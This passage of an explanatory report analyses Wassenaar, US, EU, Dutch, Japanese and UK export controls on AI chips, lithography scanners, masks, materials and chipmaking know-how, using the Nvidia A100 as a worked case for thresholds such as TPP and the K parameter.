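A likely reason the list omits immersion scanners is that they had a large civilian market, including in China, which members did not want to put under licence. Members could control them by lowering K to 0.31, so the obstacle is not technical. Foreign availability, the reason for dropping the etchers, does not easily explain the omission either, because for many years the only suppliers were ASML and Japan's Nikon, both in member states. Any tightening also needs Russia's consent, as it always has, and agreement has been harder to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

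The value of K also affects controls on components, operating software and production know-how. These generally have the same control status as the machine they are for, so those for immersion scanners are also outside the agreed list.

### Masks, mask writers and testers

The remaining lithography machines are more specialised. Sub-entry f.2 covers imprint tools that can produce features of 45 nm or less. These tools press a pattern into the resist like a stamp. Sub-entry f.4 covers machines that draw circuits directly on the wafer with an electron beam, if the beam is no wider than 15 nm or the overlay error is below 27 nm. These electron-beam machines are too slow for mass production but suit small batches because they don't need a mask.

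Item f.3 covers some mask writers, which use a focused beam to draw the pattern on the mask. A mask writer is covered if its beam's spot is smaller than 65 nm and it places the image to within 17 nm, or if it lines up a second layer with the first to within 23 nm. Members deleted a third option in 2015. These limits do not depend on the scanner that will use the mask, so a factory with uncontrolled immersion scanners may still depend on controlled equipment for its masks.

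Whether a mask is controlled depends partly on the chip it is made for. Sub-entry g covers masks designed for integrated circuits in 3.A.1, and i does the same for imprint templates. Since the A100 is outside 3.A.1, g does not cover its masks. Sub-entry h separately covers multi-layer masks for scanners using wavelengths below 245 nm if the masks have a phase shift layer, which sharpens the printed edges by delaying part of the light. Such masks are common in 193 nm lithography, so some of the A100's masks may need a licence even though the chip and the scanner do not. Sub-entry h exempts masks for ordinary memory chips.

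EUV light does not pass through glass, so an EUV mask is a mirror with many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Sub-entry j covers the blank mirror if it complies with the industry standard SEMI P37, but no sub-entry covers every finished EUV mask. A finished mask with the pattern of an uncontrolled chip can therefore be uncontrolled even if its blank was controlled.

Entry 3.B.2 covers test equipment for radio chips. One sub-entry covers equipment specially designed to measure how the microwave transistors in 3.A.1.b.3 transmit and reflect signals, and another covers equipment for testing the microwave amplifiers in 3.A.1.b.2. Members deleted a third sub-entry in 2004. The entry does not cover testers for processors or AI accelerators.

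### Materials

Group C also concerns radio and optical chips more than processors. Entry 3.C.1 covers wafers with several epitaxial layers of silicon, germanium, silicon carbide, gallium oxide, diamond, or compounds of gallium or indium with elements such as arsenic. A note exempts many gallium and indium wafers that include a "P-type" layer, which conducts through missing electrons. LEDs and many lasers need such a layer, so the note appears to spare the lighting industry from this control. The exemption does not apply if the P-type layer lies between two N-type layers, as in a common type of fast transistor.

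The controls on resists in 3.C.2 follow the same dividing line as those on scanners. The entry covers positive resists optimised for wavelengths below 193 nm and down to 15 nm, and any resist optimised for wavelengths between 15 and 1 nm, which includes EUV. Resists for 193 nm immersion lithography are not covered. Other sub-entries cover sensitive resists for electron and ion beams, resists for surface imaging, and resists for imprint tools that are themselves controlled.

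Entries 3.C.3 and 3.C.4 cover precursor chemicals for growing compound semiconductors if they are more than 99.999% pure. Entry 3.C.3 includes compounds such as trimethylgallium, which carry gallium, indium or aluminium into an MOCVD reactor. Entry 3.C.4 covers the hydrides of phosphorus, arsenic and antimony, except in mixtures that are at least 20% inert gas or hydrogen.

Entry 3.C.5 covers high-resistivity wafers and crystals, including silicon carbide, gallium nitride, aluminium nitride, gallium oxide and diamond with a resistivity above 10,000 ohm-centimetres. Entry 3.C.6 covers wafers of this kind with a further layer grown on top. A wafer that barely conducts absorbs little of a high-frequency signal, which makes it a good base for radar amplifiers. The silicon carbide wafers in electric-car power electronics have to carry current, so their resistivity is far below the limit and 3.C.5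 does not cover that large civilian market.

### Software and know-how

A country that buys a scanner still has to design a chip, correct its masks and find settings for hundreds of process steps. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, too many to lay out without design software. Light bends around the edges of small shapes on a mask and prints them distorted, so computational lithography programs predict the distortion and alter the mask to print the right shape on the wafer.

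The agreed list covers only some chipmaking software. Entry 3.D.1 covers software specially designed for developing or producing the machines in group B and many of the radio and measuring devices in group A, but not the integrated circuits in 3.A.1.a. Entry 3.D.2 covers software for operating the epitaxy, implant, wafer-handling, lithography and test equipment described above. For computational lithography, 3.D.3 covers only programs specially designed for EUV masks, not the equivalent programs for immersion scanners.

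General chip-design software is also outside the controls, except for certain software for gate-all-around transistors, covered by 3.D.6. A transistor's gate switches the current in a channel. The gate wraps around three sides of the channel in the previous generation of advanced chips, but surrounds it completely in a gate-all-around transistor, which reduces current leakage. The entry covers software specially designed for circuits with these transistors if it turns a description of the chip's logic into a finished layout file or optimises power or timing. The "specially designed" condition is difficult to apply because commercial design tools serve several kinds of transistor.

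Entry 3.E.1 covers technology for making machines and materials, as it does for chips, but not technology for using them. It therefore generally does not cover teaching a foreign engineer to operate a controlled scanner, though it does cover teaching the engineer to build one. A process recipe counts as production technology for the chips it is used to make. If those chips are outside 3.A.1, as the A100 is, 3.E.1 covers the recipe only so far as it is also "required" for a controlled chip. Under the agreed list, a company could in principle supply immersion scanners and much of the know-how for a 7 nm process without a licence.

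Two exemptions narrow 3.E.1 further. One excludes technology for most types of digital chip that works at 0.130 micrometres or coarser with three or fewer metal layers. The other excludes process design kits, the files of rules a manufacturer gives customers so that their designs suit its factory, unless the kit includes libraries for items in 3.A.1. The EU's 2025 update moved the design-kit exemption from 3E001 to the head of group E, which appears to extend it to the group's other entries.

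Know-how is harder to control than a machine. A scanner weighs many tonnes, passes through customs and needs spare parts from its maker for years, which leaves the exporting government some influence after the sale. A recipe can be emailed across a border, and nobody can take it back. Chipmakers need both, and one that buys a machine without the recipe may need years of trial and error to use it profitably. Governments therefore have reason to control both, even if they enforce controls on know-how less reliably.

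### Additions from 2018 to 2021

Several of the most forward-looking entries date from the last years before Russia invaded Ukraine, when Russia and the Western members could still agree on new controls. The United States implemented these entries in separate rules on emerging technologies, before it implemented the rest of each package.

| Agreed in December | Addition | Entry | US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
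| 2018 | Transistors with more than 5 watts across 8.5 to 31.8 GHz | 3.A.1.b.3.f | 23 May 2019 |
| 2018 | Software that restores a processor after an electromagnetic pulse | 3.D.5 | 23 May 2019 |
| 2019 | Computational lithography software for EUV masks | 3.D.3 | 5 October 2020 |
| 2019 | Know-how for finishing very flat silicon wafers | 3.E.4 | 5 October 2020 |
| 2021 | Gallium oxide and diamond | 3.C.1, 3.C.5, 3.C.6 | 15 August 2022 |
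| 2021 | Design software for gate-all-around transistors | 3.D.6 | 15 August 2022 |

The transistor entry closed a narrow gap in the existing limits, which varied by frequency band. Between 8.5 and 31.8 GHz the lowest limit was 7 watts, so a transistor that gave 6 watts across the whole range fell below every limit. Jammers that have to follow an opponent across many frequencies need that range. The software in 3.D.5 must restore a processor to normal operation within a millisecond of a pulse, without interrupting what it was doing, because electronics that have to survive a nuclear explosion need to recover this way.

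In 2019, members agreed to add two controls on advanced chip production. One covers the EUV mask software, and the other covers the know-how for slicing, grinding and polishing 300 mm silicon wafers so that the surface deviates by no more than 20 nm within a site of 26 by 8 mm. A scanner that prints very fine patterns keeps only a shallow layer in focus, so a bump of a few dozen nanometres can blur the image.

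Gallium oxide and diamond withstand higher voltages than silicon carbide or gallium nitride, and could make radar and power equipment smaller and more robust. Neither had a large commercial market in electronics when members added them to the control list. Gate-all-around transistors were not yet in commercial production either. Samsung was the first to produce them commercially, in June 2022, six months after the agreement. The US rule delayed the software control until October 2022 while officials asked companies which features were specific to these transistors.

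The EU's 2025 update took its chipmaking additions from outside the agreed Wassenaar list. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists the new entries for production machines, materials, software and know-how, all with 500-series numbers. One of them, 3E505, covers technology to develop or produce gate-all-around chips. Wassenaar members had agreed in 2021 to control the software for designing such chips, but not the know-how for making them as a class.

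## Finding what national law adds to the agreed list

No entry on the Wassenaar list clearly covers the A100, yet a company shipping one to China from the United States, or even from Germany, needs an American licence. The list is a minimum. Members may also control other items, and since 2022 many have done so, alone or in coordination with a few allies.

The usual explanation for these national additions is that Russia's veto makes it hard to agree on new entries. According to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, the EU added controls in 2025 on items that had broad support among its members and partners but no agreement at Wassenaar. The explanation is plausible, but members negotiate in confidence, so outsiders cannot see who opposed what. The plenary also still agrees on less contentious items, such as lasers and cameras in 2025.

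The AI chip controls that the United States wanted were aimed largely at China. They would have fitted badly into the agreed list even without Russia, because the Initial Elements state that the Arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states.

### The US test for AI accelerators

In October 2022 the United States created entry 3A090 for AI chips. Its present measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), counts arithmetic at any precision:

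TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, so an exporter can usually calculate the figure used in 3A090 by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, so the result is the same. At 64 bits the result is only 1,248, but the rule uses the highest figure. The US threshold is 4,800, so 3A090 covers the A100 by a margin of 4%.

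The first version of 3A090 also required a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 with that connection slowed to 400. In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is now covered if its density is at least 5.92. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres and has a density of 6.04. If Nvidia split the design into two separate chips, each would have a TPP of 2,496 and the same density, so 3A090 would still cover both.

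| Chip | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | TPP | In US entry 3A090? | At or above the EU's 2025 line of 6,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | No | No |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Yes | No |
| RTX 4090, a gaming card | 330 | 5,280 | Yes | No |
| H100 and H200 | 990 | 15,840 | Yes | Yes |
| B300 | 2,250 | At least 36,000 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with a total processing performance (TPP) just below 2,400, the threshold for another part of 3A090. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway. US officials can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, so a chip that no entry covers may still need a licence for export.

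Whether a chip in 3A090 needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will use it. The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule restored the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries: D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also extended the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Sales to American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter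 reports them.

For other destinations, such as Germany, the licence requirement depends on the customer. Exporters already needed a licence to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever that company operated. The new rule extends this to computing power that such companies rent. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide them with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one. Systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media are exempt.

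Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made outside the United States with American technology can be subject to US law. For example, TSMC makes the A100 in Taiwan, but a German dealer who resells one to China needs an American licence even if no entry on a European control list applies.

An item that requires a licence can still be exported if the licence is granted. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 bound for China and Macau. That range includes the A100 and the H200 but not the B300. Exporters must show, among other things, that the chip is on sale in the United States and in sufficient supply there, according to Global Sanctions' *US amends China semiconductor export licensing procedure* (2026).

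Chip factories must also presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a, the entry's strictest part, unless the designer has US approval or the factory can show otherwise. The November rule gives factories fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence.

### The parameter that catches immersion scanners

The Netherlands and Japan, home to the only makers of immersion scanners, added their own equipment controls in 2023. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July and cover 23 types of equipment. Licensing is simpler for exports to 42 favoured destinations. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September and included deposition machines as well as scanners.

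These controls change one number in the agreed formula and add a second test. Lowering K from 0.35 to 0.25 cuts an immersion scanner's minimum resolvable feature size (MRF) from 50 nm to 35.7 nm, below the 45 nm limit. A dry 193 nm scanner has an MRF of 51.9 nm at the lower K, so it stays outside the controls. The US entry has also used 0.25 since October 2023.

The second test is 'dedicated chuck overlay', which measures how far a scanner misplaces a new pattern relative to one that the same machine printed earlier. The 2023 Dutch limit was 1.50 nm. ASML rates its NXT:2000i at 1.4 nm, which is controlled, and its older NXT:1980Di at 1.6 nm, which was not controlled under that limit.

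The United States set a wider limit of 2.40 nm for machines going to advanced Chinese factories. It also removed the usual allowance for foreign goods with little American content, so ASML could need a US licence to ship the NXT:1980Di from the Netherlands. The US rule exempted exports from countries with their own control. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, so it regained control of licensing decisions for those machines.

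The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have since expanded their controls. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added more chipmaking machines, the stacked memory that AI accelerators use, and new rules on foreign-made equipment. Japan extended its list in 2024 to scanning electron microscopes for examining chips and to know-how for gate-all-around transistors. The Netherlands added measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

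### The EU's 500 series

EU law lets a member state keep a national control list, and the Dutch controls began this way. VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023) describes the first official compilation, which included lists from only the Netherlands and Spain. Finland later added a list. A chip or machine could therefore need a licence in one member state but not in its neighbour, even though the EU is a single market.

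In November 2025 the EU moved many of these items into its common list, as the 500 series. The Commission may update the list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes, and Wassenaar had not agreed these items. A recital of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) addresses this by stating that on 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

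The Commission's power refers to what states have accepted as members of a regime, which need not mean a decision of the regime's plenary. That is one response to the objections that a commitment the Arrangement never adopted is not a Wassenaar commitment and that Cyprus is not a member. The Parliament and the Council could have stopped the regulation but did not.

The chip entry, 3A501.a.16, covers integrated circuits with a TPP of 6,000 or more. It has no density test, so the A100, with a TPP of 4,992, falls outside the 2025 text. A technical note limits the count to dense calculations. Nvidia also advertises double the speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros in a neural network, and using that speed would give the A100 a TPP of 9,984.

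The regulation's worked example conflicts with its formula. It gives 300 teraflops at 16 bits as enough to reach 6,000, but 300 × 16 is 4,800. The correct figure is 375 teraflops. The drafters seem to have adapted an American example and changed only half of it. The A100, at 312 teraflops, lies between the two figures, so an exporter who relied on the example would wrongly conclude that the entry covers it. The formula should prevail over the example, but a written answer from the licensing authority would be useful.

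Entry 4A507 covers computers and assemblies, including servers, that contain chips from 3A501.a.16. Whether an eight-chip A100 server is controlled therefore depends on the older test of Adjusted Peak Performance, in which the weight to apply is uncertain. The status of uncut wafers is less clear, because the note that applies chip limits to wafers lists parts of 3A001 but omits 3A501, perhaps by oversight.

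Entry 3B501 fills several gaps in the agreed list for machines. Its scanner test uses K = 0.25 and an overlay limit of 1.50 nm, so it covers the NXT:2000i but not the NXT:1980Di, which is left to Dutch law. The entry also covers finished EUV masks for chips outside 3A001, as well as pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the masks.

National laws also control etching and deposition machines again, years after Wassenaar members removed them from the agreed list, but only machines with features that advanced factories need. For example, the controls cover etchers that remove silicon germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. To make a gate-all-around transistor, a factory stacks thin layers of the two materials and then etches away the silicon germanium, which leaves silicon channels with room for the gate to surround them. A less selective etcher would also etch the channels.

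Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288 has applied since 20 November 2026. According to AEB, it adds equipment to 3B501 for molybdenum and ruthenium deposition, EUV lithography and masks, and single-wafer cleaning, and it widens the range of integrated circuits in 3A501. The Brussels Times reports that the newly controlled chips include some with "one or more digital processing units". The 2025 text of 3A501.a.16 opens with almost the same phrase, so the update probably widens that entry or adds a related one.

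AEB's guide gives no thresholds. If the threshold is still 6,000 and TPP is still the only test, the control still doesn't cover the A100. A threshold of 4,992 or lower would cover it, as would a density test like the American one. An exporter has to check the current threshold and tests in the Official Journal before relying on the 2025 result.

Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs explained in *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* (2025) that the Finnish entry for AI chips, 3A901.c, differs from the EU's and continues to apply where the EU entry does not. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, notes that other member states can require licences for items on Finland's list if they have told the exporter that the goods could be used in ways that threaten public security or human rights. A French company exporting an A100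 may therefore have to check Finland's list.

### The United Kingdom

In 2024, before the EU acted, the UK's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* created PL9013, a national entry for electronics that applied to every destination. The UK has since adopted the same 500-series numbers as the EU, which makes the two lists easier to compare, but their thresholds may still differ.

New UK regulations, SI 2026/1150, were due to take effect on 1 December 2026. In *Notice to Exporters 2026/24*, the UK's Export Control Joint Unit announced changes to controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials as part of the country's "wider international commitments". The notice contains no figures. As in the EU, the A100 is covered only if the amended 3A501.a.16, or a new entry beside it, either sets a TPP threshold of 4,992 or lower or uses another measure that the chip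 meets.

Northern Ireland remains under the EU's dual-use rules, so an exporter in Belfast has to check the EU text, while one in Bristol has to check the British text.

| State | Legal instrument | AI-chip entry | Added tool entries | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export Administration Regulations, as amended on 19 November 2026 | 3A090: TPP of 4,800, or less with high density | Parts of 3B001; 3B993 | Chips: groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, Macau and five more countries, plus some data centres anywhere. Tools: mainly China and other embargoed countries |
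| EU | Regulation 2021/821, as amended by 2026/2288 | 3A501.a.16: TPP of 6,000 in the 2025 text | 3B501, 3B503, 3B504 | All outside the EU |
| Netherlands | National list | None; the EU entry applies | Lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment | All outside the EU |
| Japan | Equipment controls of July 2023, later extended | None in the 2023 controls | 23 types of equipment in 2023 | All, with simpler licensing for 42 |
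| United Kingdom | SI 2026/1150 | 3A501.a.16 | 3B501 | All |

Taiwan models its list on the EU's. In 2025 it also began to require licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC. US controls on stacked memory extend to products that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea.

### Whether the allies need a new regime

These national entries already resemble a shared list, and governments evidently negotiated much of the text together outside the Arrangement. The EU and US entry numbers differ in only one digit for scanning electron microscopes (3B503 and 3B903) and for gate-all-around know-how (3E505 and 3E905). Since September 2024, a US licence exception has also allowed exports of some of these items to countries with equivalent controls.

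In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former head of US dual-use controls, and the researcher Emily Weinstein proposed a new regime of close allies that could control technology for strategic reasons beyond those Wassenaar recognises. A small group of chip-producing states could decide faster than Wassenaar's 42 members, and Russia would have no vote. Members of a formal regime could also share information about refused licences, so that a buyer refused in one country could not simply apply in another.

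Its members would still have to agree on what the controls are for. The Wassenaar criteria concern military capability, but the January 2026 US rule also refers to maintaining American technological superiority and leadership in AI, an aim that European governments have less reason to share. *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (Euronews, 30 November 2026) reported that the EU had told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe. The US rule published eleven days earlier gives some idea of the pressure Washington could apply, since the Commerce Department is considering import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

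The US government would reply that a control with one large gap protects nobody, because if American toolmakers lose a sale to a Dutch or Japanese rival, the Chinese factory still gets its machine. That is a good argument for common entries but a weaker one for common licensing decisions, since governments can agree that a scanner needs a licence and still judge a particular buyer differently. The commitments of May 2025 are more modest in this sense, covering common entries but not common licensing decisions, and they attracted all 27 EU members. A treaty-like regime with a shared policy on China would probably attract fewer.

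The present arrangement burdens exporters. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* advises companies to check both EU and national requirements, and a dealer in AI chips must also check American law. Under the November rule, data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's statements about whether earlier deployments were legal contestable, so operators are also unsure whether their past conduct was lawful. Common entries reduce this burden within the EU, but they do little about American rules that still apply each time a chip is resold.

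It is also uncertain how well the controls work. SMIC must have used machines it already had to make the 7 nm processor in the Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023, because the Dutch scanner controls began only on 1 September. Critics took the phone as proof that the controls had failed, but it is better evidence that they came late than that they cannot work. The November 2026 rule points to a more lasting weakness, which is that Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad that they could not import. To close that route, regulators would have to monitor customers and data centres, which they cannot do through thresholds in a control list.
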